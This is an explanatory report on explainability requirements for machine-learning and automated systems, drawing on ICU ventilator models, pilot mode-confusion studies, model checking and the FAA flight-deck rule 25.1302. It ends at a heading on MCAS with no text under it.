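# Explainability requirements for machine-learning systems in aviation, emergency management and health care

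## What explainability means and who needs it

Explainability requirements specify what information an automated system must give people about how it produces its results. Regulators and standards bodies have begun to write them because pilots, emergency dispatchers, forecasters and clinicians increasingly act on the output of machine-learning systems whose workings they cannot inspect. In an intensive care unit, for instance, a screen may rate a patient ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour, and the doctor may have a few minutes to decide whether to act on that rating. If the rating is wrong and the doctor follows it, the patient may be unable to breathe unaided, but ignoring a correct rating keeps the patient on the ventilator unnecessarily.

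*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a research model for this decision. Its developers trained two neural networks (programs built from many simple arithmetic units) on the records of 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on 231 others. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. An explanation method then showed that the first network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, and a good deal to things a clinician would look at, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender. This difference is useful to someone choosing between the networks, although McDermid and colleagues warn that it does not prove the first is less biased. It is much less useful to a doctor who needs to know whether the prediction for a particular patient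 is wrong. The explanation charts also took a minute or two to compute.

### Written rules and trained parameters

Programmed automation follows rules that engineers wrote. A simple thermostat has one rule, which switches the boiler on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. Safety-critical software is much larger, but engineers can still trace its behaviour back to a decision somebody made, because they set requirements, derive a design, write the code and test it against the requirements.

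A learned model contains no such rules to find. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a machine-learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. In the commonest kind of training, developers choose the form of the function, g, and collect N examples, each pairing an input x with the right answer y. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ to make the total error as small as it can:

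total error = L(g(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(g(x_N; θ), y_N)

Here L is a cost function, which measures how far an output is from the right answer. For the ventilator model, x is a set of measurements on a patient and y records whether that patient was ready for weaning. The developers choose the data, the form of g and the cost function, but nobody sets the values of θ by hand.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes neural networks as a break in the chain of requirements. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can show that they match. In a neural network, the lowest level is the network itself, with perhaps thousands of numerical weights, and no one can trace a weight to something the aircraft needs. Engineers may also be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour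 they are supposed to examine in failure analysis. The FAA illustrates the change with collision-avoidance systems, which warn crews about nearby traffic. Engineers designed the algorithm of the older system, TCAS, around scenarios, while its successor, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models produced by machine learning.

Both regulators are starting with the easier case, a model that stops changing before it is used in flight. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and treats "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, as a research topic.

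Even a frozen model may have learned something its developers never intended. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes two cases. Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model for detecting pneumonia relied on marks in the X-rays that were peculiar to particular hospitals. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 a risk model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications, because it could not account for the aggressive care such patients usually get. No programmer would have written either rule, and testing the models on more data from the same hospitals might not have exposed the problems.

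Certifiers want developers to state an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a learned component should work. For a robot lawnmower, the domain might be dry grass and gentle slopes. Outside its domain, a model will often still return an answer, and that answer may look like any other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) treats the domain as central to the European approach and proposes a method for defining it, because developers lacked detailed guidance.

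### Terms from the study of people and automation

Operators may not understand a system even when programmers wrote all its rules. Fully programmed automation has surprised pilots for decades, often because they lost track of what it was set to do. Much of the vocabulary for discussing machine-learning systems comes from research on this problem.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
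| Mode | A setting of an automated system in which the same input or situation produces a particular behaviour | With caps lock on, the "a" key types "A" |
| Mode confusion | The operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, or misjudges what the mode will do | Someone types a password three times without noticing caps lock |
| Automation surprise | An event in which automation acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect | A car on adaptive cruise control speeds up on the exit ramp because the vehicle in front has gone |
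| Mental model | A person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do | Someone sets the thermostat to 30 in the belief that the room will warm up faster |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next | A driver sees brake lights, takes them for a queue and expects to stop |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it | A driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign |

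Most people who hold the wrong mental model in the thermostat example get by. A wrong mental model causes harm in unusual cases, when the machine behaves differently from what the user expects.

### Transparency, explanations and interpretable models

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's purpose, state, limits, data and performance. Explainability is a system's capability to give people usable information on how it produces its results. In an intensive care unit, for example, transparency includes telling doctors that a model errs about one time in eight, which helps them decide how far to rely on it in general. A display showing that tonight's rating rests mainly on the patient's alertness and breathing explains a single output, and gives the doctor a clue about that patient that the error rate cannot provide.

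Official documents define the terms differently. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, acknowledges that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE, treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses the word only for the rationale behind a single prediction. A rule that requires "transparency" may therefore require an explanation of each output or no explanation at all, depending on who wrote it.

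It also matters whether an explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate method. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few inputs, is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after training, much as a commentator explains a chess computer's move without having seen its search. One such method covers parts of an image in turn, measures how much the prediction changes each time, and treats the parts that change it most as the important ones.

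Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. When a model can be read directly, its calculation is the explanation, so the two always match. A post-hoc explanation is produced separately and may not match. It can sound sensible and still be unfaithful, as when someone who bought a car for its colour talks about its fuel economy. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) warns that post-hoc methods are approximations, can mislead, and need great care in medicine.

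Some researchers conclude that only interpretable models should be used for critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues are less strict because they argue that simple models are less powerful and may perform worse. The choice depends mainly on how much worse a simple model performs on the specific task, which developers can measure. There is no reason to expect the same result for ventilators and flood forecasts.

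### Four audiences

An end user is the person who acts on the system's output during operations, such as the driver who follows a satnav, but not the technician who updates its maps. Operational explainability serves that person before or during the task. A washing machine that displays "door open" is a simple example. Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, much as a car's fault code serves a mechanic. EASA makes the same distinction because these specialists want detail on the system's inner workings, while end users want explanations that fit the operation.

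| Audience | What they need | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Grounds for acting or not acting on this output, and an idea of what the system will do next | Seconds or minutes during the task; hours in training |
| Developers | Where the model fails, and which data or inputs are responsible | Weeks or months, over repeated versions |
| Certifiers | Evidence that the model performs across its operational design domain, with test results and the origin of the training data | Months, before the system enters service |
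| Investigators | A record of inputs, outputs and, if possible, reasons in the period before the event | Months, after the event |

McDermid and colleagues add patients, others affected by a prediction, courts and insurers to this list, and Winfield and colleagues add the general public. These groups have real claims, especially to contest a decision, but they do not operate the system or vouch for its safety.

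P7001, which IEEE has since ratified, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each audience. For the end users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?". For accident investigators, the scale starts with a recording device, followed by standardised data logs, a log of the reasons for high-level decisions, and tools for visualising that log. A robot can score well on one scale and badly on the other. An assessor checks whether each feature is present, which is easy enough for a manual, but it is harder to establish whether the reason given by a "why" function is the real one.

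### What an explanation is for

What an explanation should contain depends on the user's purpose as well as the audience, because the same person needs different things at different times. A pilot studying a system before a flight wants to predict its behaviour. General principles and worked cases help with this, and the "what if" function in P7001 is meant to help users build a mental model. During a task, the user may need to catch an error, so the explanation has to address the specific output and be available before the decision is made. It also has to help the user recognise when the output is wrong. An explanation that only makes every output more persuasive will make users more likely to accept errors, and Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that explanation features can produce over-confidence in a model.

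A driver whose car hands back control needs to know what the car was doing and what now needs attention, and has almost no time for anything else. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations delivered that quickly would help drivers in practice. They suggest that a more powerful model might be justifiable in a car if its explanations can at least help people investigate incidents later.

Approving a system requires evidence about the whole range of its behaviour, so a convincing explanation of one case contributes little. How much the certifier must establish depends on who oversees the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that learned models in medical imaging commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. In many other safety-critical fields, developers are expected to demonstrate safety before deployment,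 without relying on a human to intervene. Finding the cause of a failure depends on records that someone decided beforehand to keep. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, Ward contrasts projects that must be able to explain an accident for legal reasons with projects that cannot permit one and so prioritise prediction.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, nor any trend towards one. London puts accuracy first, as the approach consistent with evidence-based medicine, while Floridi considers explainability necessary. Some of this disagreement is probably about what explanations are for. Good trial results may be enough to justify using a model but still leave a doctor unable to tell when it is wrong about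 a particular patient. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) adds that a system can be reliable without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanations still had to be proven in practice.

While drafting their standard, Winfield and colleagues found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance when they could not foresee what a group would want transparency for. A rule that the ventilator model "shall explain its predictions" has the same problem because it doesn't state a purpose. A bar chart or a paragraph of text would satisfy it, whether or not it helped the patient. If the rule states a purpose, such as helping doctors catch wrong ratings, a hospital can test whether an explanation achieves it. The hospital can give one group of doctors the rating and a minute with the explanation, give another group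 only the rating, and count how many wrong and how many right ratings each group rejects.

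## How pilots lose track of the flight management system

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have worked with automation that acts on its own, and researchers have used simulators to test how well pilots understand it. Much of this research concerns the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a planned route from shortly after take-off to landing. Engineers wrote all its rules, and pilots moving to an aircraft with one take a course that ends with a four-hour simulator check. Many of these pilots still cannot predict what the system will do in unusual situations.

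### Modes and where they appear

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the flight management system on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type a whole flight plan, with target altitudes and speeds along the route, on a keyboard with a small screen. They can also use the mode control panel, a separate strip of knobs and buttons, to dial in a single heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb and press a button for the mode for reaching or holding it.

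| Mode | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | Follows the altitudes and speeds in the typed flight plan, within the limit set by the altitude on the panel |
| Level change | Climbs or descends to the altitude on the panel while holding a chosen airspeed |
| Vertical speed | Climbs or descends at a chosen number of feet per minute |
| Altitude hold | Stays at one altitude |
| Approach | Follows radio beams down to the runway |

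The system also changes mode without a command. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, for example, the system switches to altitude hold. Other changes protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for a climb so steep that the airspeed drops too far, the system switches to level change mode to recover the speed. The rate of climb may then change sharply without any input from the pilot.

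A row of short labels on the main flight display, called the flight mode annunciations, shows pilots the active mode. Thrust, turning, and climbing or descending have separate labels, and a green box surrounds a new label for about ten seconds. The buttons that select modes are on a different panel. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). They also found that some pilots wrongly assume every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the flight plan.

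### The survey and the simulator experiment

Sarter and Woods began by surveying 737-300 pilots at one airline. They reused statements from an earlier study by Earl Wiener, which found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still surprised by its automation, and that about 20% did not understand all its modes. The results were similar. Sarter and Woods also asked the pilots to describe actual incidents. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had incidents to report may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots had than of how common it was.

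Vertical navigation produced the most reports, and 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In one incident, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without correcting the cruise altitude in the flight plan. At the point where its descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, and the speed rose to the limit.

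Sarter and Woods then ran an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type, and six were finishing their transition training. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a part-task trainer, a fixed simulator built for teaching the flight management system. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures.

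The researchers designed the flight around the problems reported in the survey. Some of their probes were ordinary tasks, such as entering a new route. Others tested whether pilots understood how the system worked. For example, the instructor cleared the pilot for an approach to see whether they would remember to lower the altitude on the panel first, because the aircraft would not descend otherwise. A third group tested mode awareness, or whether the pilot knew which mode was active, what its target was and what would come next. Before each expected change, such as levelling off, the researchers asked which labels would appear. They asked these questions during quiet phases of the flight so that pilots could answer in context.

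| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Changing a route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach, entering altitude restrictions | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Describing how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predicting the two main thrust labels during take-off | 15 missed at least one |
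| Saying at what altitude go-around mode becomes available on landing | 15 could not |
| Leaving approach mode once the aircraft is following both radio beams | 7 knew no method, and 7 others mixed a working method with one that fails |

The aborted take-off shows how a small gap in knowledge could matter. At the start of a take-off, the autothrottle, a motor that moves the engine levers, pushes them forward to take-off thrust and keeps driving them there until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then changes to a mode called throttle hold, in which the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 80 knots, they stay back as the pilot expects, but if the pilot pulls them back at 40 knots and lets go, the autothrottle pushes them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop.

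Sixteen pilots said that at 40 knots they would pull the throttles back, apply reverse thrust and brake manually. When prompted about the autothrottle, three of them realised they had left it out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four pilots who disconnected the autothrottle straight away, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected. In the debriefing, three of the pilots who had answered wrongly could describe the modes correctly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, because the pilots could recite the facts but did not apply them when the situation called for it.

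In the approach mode task, air traffic control might need the aircraft to turn away at once to avoid a collision. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button a second time would release the mode, which it does not. Another probe removed the signal for the glide slope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign was that some symbols vanished from the display, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at it. Just over half could say what would follow from the loss, and 15% could say what would be different below 1,500 feet. (These percentages fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, so the researchers may not have questioned everyone.)

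Flying experience helped pilots avoid some mistakes. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, which did not include the aborted take-off. This would be expected if pilots learn mainly from ordinary flights, where take-offs are seldom aborted. On ordinary flights, pilots also have little reason to suspect gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

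The experiment has several weaknesses. The 20 pilots were paid volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, the result for the aborted take-off would be compatible with anything from about 56% to 94% of all such pilots making the same omission. They described the abort instead of performing it, and some argued later that in a real one they would have kept their hands on the levers. Sarter and Woods doubt this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them, but they could not test it in the trainer. No second line pilot was present to catch mistakes, and the researchers made no video or audio recordings that others could check. The results are good evidence that experienced pilots had serious gaps in their knowledge of this aircraft, but they cannot show how often those gaps led to errors in flight, or whether pilots of current airliners have the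 same ones.

### What pilots look at

A pilot who doesn't know every rule might still manage by reading the mode labels. Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, including Sarter, tested this by recording the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots on a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour using real airline checklists and procedures, then took a test of their mental models. The team published its results in 2007.

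The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels, according to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA. They preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing, through its speed, altitude and attitude. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the share of mode changes that pilots had not looked at within 20 seconds:

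| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic, and expected from what the aircraft was doing | 31% |
| Automatic, and less expected | 40% |

Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing finding that 30–40% of mode changes go undetected. That figure probably comes from the same experiment, since Boeing took part in it and the range matches, so it should not count as separate confirmation. The eye-tracking data also don't establish that pilots failed to detect the changes, because they show only where a pilot looked.

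Pilots who did look often missed the significance of what they saw. Three times in each flight, the experimenters displayed a label that was wrong for that phase and left it up for several minutes. Pilots looked at the false label on 31 occasions and called it out as wrong once. However, the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who cross-checked speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong.

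That objection does not apply to another event in the same flight, because the mode was real. After a change of cruise altitude, the system switched to a vertical navigation mode in which the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label during the cruise but did nothing, and seven either never looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. The label was correct and visible throughout, but it helped only pilots who remembered what that mode does at the top of a descent.

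Björklund and colleagues found much the same in 2006 with six two-pilot crews in a newer 737 simulator. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the crews were supposed to look at each mode change, verify it and call it out. The crews did not visually check about 40% of the 418 changes with usable data. In 114 of the 146 formal call-outs, the pilot spoke before looking at the label. These pilots were presumably announcing the mode they expected, which defeats the purpose of the check. In this study, it made little difference whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change.

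Pilots did somewhat better in a later experiment, for which Dill and Young recorded ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator in 2015. According to Sarter's review, the monitoring pilot looked at the mode labels on average about every four seconds, and at least one of the two pilots was looking at them for about 12% of the flight. Modes matter a good deal during an approach, and these crews had two qualified pilots, so the 2007 figures may exaggerate how much pilots neglect the labels in some phases of flight. But frequent glances do not show that the crews understood the labels. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* makes this point about the 2007 results, and adds that operators may be aware of information they never looked at directly.

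In 2024, Sarter still found few eye-tracking studies of pilots in modern airliners. Only five of the 20 studies she reviewed collected data on how pilots monitor automation, and most of the 20 recorded one pilot instead of the whole crew.

### How surprises arise

Airline pilots have reported similar problems. Rosenkrans describes a 737-700 that was turning towards an assigned heading in December 2007 when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The system dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn at the assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened. Pilots file such reports voluntarily, so the reports confirm that mode confusion happens on airline flights but cannot be used to work out how often.

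Pilots who have lost track of the automation tend to ask the same questions. Building on Wiener's work, Woods and Sarter (1998) list several in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*: what is it doing now, why did it do this, what will it do next, and how did I get into this mode? The questions correspond closely to situation awareness, but are about the automation instead of the weather or traffic.

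Woods and Sarter conclude that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions come together:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding command.
- The user's mental model of how it works in different situations has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The aborted take-off meets all three conditions. The autothrottle moves the levers by itself, most of the pilots did not know about the change at 64 knots, and the only sign of it is a small label that few people would read while trying to stop an aircraft. Any one of them may be harmless on its own, because a pilot with a complete mental model could predict an uncommanded change, and a clear display could alert a pilot who had not predicted it.

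Woods and Sarter drew the conditions from surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and did not vary them one at a time. Their list therefore describes what surprises tend to have in common, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how much fixing one condition alone would help. Some surprises occur without all three conditions. Rosenkrans also reports that in 2007 a DC-9 began to climb away from its cruising altitude because the first officer, while cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe, had accidentally knocked the autopilot into climb mode. The crew noticed only when an altitude alert went off.

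Woods and Sarter point out that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements rather than from the displays. By then the aircraft may already have flown through its assigned altitude. Sarter and Woods describe the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could select it directly, but it also came on if they dialled in a lower altitude while within about 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Four years later an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after its crew and autopilot had worked against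 each other, and that accident helped to bring about new certification rules.

### Too much automation or too little feedback

People in the industry disagreed about what caused such accidents. Woods and Sarter quote La Burthe, who in 1997 blamed the "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of aircraft that had nothing wrong with them, and objected to human-factors specialists who opposed automation as such. Designers told Woods and Sarter that the systems had performed as designed. Others thought the aircraft were over-automated and that pilots should do more of the flying. Donald Norman had disagreed with this view in 1990, arguing that the problem was inappropriate feedback and interaction. Woods and Sarter agree with Norman. They think that blaming either "human error" or "over-automation" makes the same mistake of treating the pilot and the machine as separate components and asking which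 of them failed.

They describe the cockpit systems of the time as "strong but sometimes silent". Sidney Dekker and Woods have since written about automation that is strong, silent and wrong. Such a system can move the aircraft, does so on faulty data or in a situation its designers did not foresee, and gives the crew little sign of what it is doing.

The simulator experiment provides some evidence on this dispute, because Sarter and Woods also recorded which modes pilots preferred. When experienced pilots had to intercept a course at low altitude, 93% used the simpler modes on the panel, and 79% did so for a climb with a speed restriction. At 29,000 feet, where they had time to type, 79% used vertical navigation for an unplanned descent. The pilots still used automation, but they gave up its most capable modes when they were busy, which is when help would have been most valuable. Wiener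 called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds work in hectic ones.

This counts against simply removing automation, but poor feedback explains only part of the problem. The 747-400 pilots had a correct label as feedback, and nine of them looked at it without acting. More labels like it probably would not have helped them. They needed to know what the mode would do at the top of the descent, so a display that showed the planned path, or warned that the aircraft would stay level, might have been more useful. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared displays.

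The critics of over-automation are also right that every additional option gives pilots more to learn and keep track of. The 737-300 had at least five methods of changing altitude, and pilots had to know when to use each one and how to tell which was active. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach such systems. Boeing researchers tried to address both complaints in a prototype that Rosenkrans describes. Its seven modes also covered approaches, landings and taxiing, and its labels described the aircraft's behaviour in plain words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". The prototype reduced the number of rules a pilot had to remember while keeping automatic flight.

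### Finding a mode confusion before flight

Engineers write down every mode and every rule for changing between modes, so a computer can search the rules for likely surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes describing both the automation and the operator's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

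*Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) mentions a suitable case. In a series of realistic simulated flights reported by Palmer in 1995, an automatic mode change led a pilot to cancel, without meaning to, the function that would have taken the aircraft to its assigned altitude. A simplified version is enough to show the method. Suppose that a pilot sets a target of 5,000 feet and starts to climb. The aircraft's machine has four states:

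- **Armed:** climbing, and due to level off at the target.
- **Capture:** close to the target, and levelling off.
- **Hold:** level at the target.
- **Unarmed:** climbing, with no target.

The pilot's machine has only two states, "climbing to 5,000" and "level at 5,000". The pilot can turn a wheel at any time to adjust the rate of climb.

| Event | Aircraft's machine | Pilot's machine |
|---|---|---|
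| Pilot turns the wheel early in the climb | Stays in armed | Stays in climbing to 5,000 |
| Aircraft comes close to 5,000 feet | Armed → capture | Stays in climbing to 5,000 |
| Pilot turns the wheel during capture | Capture → unarmed | Stays in climbing to 5,000 |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet from capture | Capture → hold | Climbing to 5,000 → level at 5,000 |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet while unarmed | Stays in unarmed | Climbing to 5,000 → level at 5,000 |

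The machines differ because of the third row. The pilot believes the wheel changes only the rate of climb, which is true until the aircraft enters capture. From then on, turning the wheel also cancels the level-off, and the aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet. The pilot may have turned the wheel on hundreds of climbs without trouble, and each climb will have strengthened the wrong mental model.

A model checker is a program that runs the two machines side by side and visits every combination of states they can reach. The analyst gives it a rule that must always hold, which in this case is that the aircraft must never be unarmed while the pilot believes it will level off, or has levelled off, at 5,000 feet. Four aircraft states and two pilot states make eight possible pairs, of which five can occur:

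1. Armed, climbing to 5,000
2. Capture, climbing to 5,000
3. Hold, level at 5,000
4. Unarmed, climbing to 5,000
5. Unarmed, level at 5,000

The fourth and fifth pairs break the rule. The program prints the shortest route to a violation, in which the aircraft comes close to its target and then the pilot turns the wheel. A person could find this by hand in such a small example. With 25 modes and dozens of inputs, there are far too many combinations to check by hand, and a test pilot might never happen to turn the wheel in the few seconds that matter.

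Rushby notes that each scenario found this way shows where the design, training or procedures may need to change. A designer could alter the third row so that turning the wheel during capture returns the aircraft to armed. When run again, the checker would find only the first three pairs, none of which breaks the rule. The airline could instead teach pilots that the wheel cancels a capture, which adds a state to the pilot's machine. That works only if pilots notice the automatic mode change that starts the capture, and the 747-400 pilots failed to look at roughly a third of such changes.

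Several groups have applied formal methods to the problem. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues searched specifications for features that tend to confuse operators, such as indirect mode changes. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann checked whether a display gives its user enough information to predict the next mode. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) was part of a NASA programme to find possible sources of confusion in digital flight decks. Rosenkrans reports that a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified version of a regional jet's flight guidance system in 2003. Although the analysis was partial, the team found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

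A state machine leaves out much of the physics. In the example, an aircraft that re-arms just below its target while climbing fast might overshoot anyway, and the model would not show it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines the exhaustive search with simulations of how the aircraft and its pilots behave over time.

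The pilot's half of the model is harder to get right than the aircraft's, because engineers can take the aircraft's half from the specification but somebody has to decide what the pilot believes. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider models of people much harder to build than models of machines or their surroundings, because psychological and social influences are difficult to formalize. Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots held several different wrong beliefs about approach mode alone. If the checker finds no problems, that shows only that the aircraft will not surprise a pilot who thinks exactly as the model assumes, so an analyst would need to repeat the check for each common misunderstanding. The method also depends on a written list of modes and transitions, which a learned model does not have.

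## The flight-deck rule on predictable behaviour, and the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, certification rules covered cockpit controls, labels and alerts but did little to ensure that crews could follow what the automation was doing. Europe adopted a general rule on this in 2006, and the United States followed in 2013. The rule is the closest equivalent to an explainability requirement for conventional aircraft. It formally applied to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

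### From Nagoya to the rule

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya when the first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds thrust and raises the nose to abandon a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot while still trying to land. The first officer pushed the control column forward, moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail. The autopilot countered by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface that carries the elevators, to raise the nose. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. By the time the captain gave up the landing, the stabiliser was close to its limit. The aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

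The FAA responded by forming a human factors team. Its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, found weaknesses in how crews of many aircraft types managed and kept track of automation. The team made 51 recommendations, including that certifiers examine flight decks for human performance problems.

FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the notice that announced the American rule, describes how a working group of manufacturers, pilots and regulators reviewed the existing requirements. The group reported in June 2004 that the requirements needed more explicit provisions on crew error. Europe turned the group's text into CS 25.1302 two years later. The American version, 14 CFR 25.1302, took effect in July 2013, nineteen years after the Nagoya crash.

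Boeing welcomed the proposal and had no specific comments. Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and that regulators had little experience of judging them. The FAA replied that differences of opinion came from having no criteria at all. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, commented that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version. It also pointed out that most projects modify an already certified aircraft, and that such projects often do not have to meet the latest rules. The 737 MAX was a project of this kind.

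### What the rule requires

The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for, using each item alone and together with the other cockpit equipment. The rule, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, has four clauses in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations.

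Clause (a) requires the controls and information that the crew needs for its tasks. Cessna read this as a demand for much longer flight manuals, but the FAA answered that the clause is mainly meant to make the installed equipment provide the information.

Clause (b) requires those controls and that information to be clear, precise enough for the task, and accessible in a way that suits how urgently and how often the crew needs them. They must also make the crew aware of how its actions affect the aircraft, if safety depends on that awareness. For example, a pilot who selects a new autopilot mode should be able to see that the selection worked.

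Clause (c) requires that the equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" be "predictable and unambiguous", and that the crew be able to intervene. The FAA explains these terms in guidance with the same title as the notice, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). A qualified crew should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, and have enough information to predict what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. Displays should show what an automated system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. Confused pilots asked researchers similar questions in the simulator studies of mode awareness.

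Clause (d) covers the mistakes that even well-trained pilots will make with well-designed equipment. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them detect an error, recover from it or avoid it, for instance with a guard over a switch. The clause excludes lapses of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under duress.

The FAA deliberately distinguishes the behaviour a crew perceives from the functional logic behind it, much of which the crew neither knows nor needs to know. Pilots must understand how to use a software-controlled system and what its limits are, but they need not understand its code, and the rule gives them no right to an account of its internal logic. Knowing why the system did something therefore means knowing a reason such as "the aircraft has reached its target altitude". Engineers can supply such reasons much more easily for programmed automation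 than for a learned model, which is one of the problems Europe's proposals for aviation AI address.

To show compliance, a manufacturer lists the features that crews interact with and the tasks each one supports. It rates each feature for novelty, for complexity as the crew experiences it, and for integration, meaning how far it depends on other systems. It then agrees with the FAA on which features need extra scrutiny and what evidence to supply for each requirement. If a cursor control is identical to one on an approved aircraft, a written statement of similarity may be enough. Other features may need an engineering analysis, or trials with pilots in a simulator or in flight. For a new way of managing displays, the FAA does not accept analysis alone. So the amount of testing depends heavily on whether the manufacturer recognises that a feature is new.

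### What MCAS did

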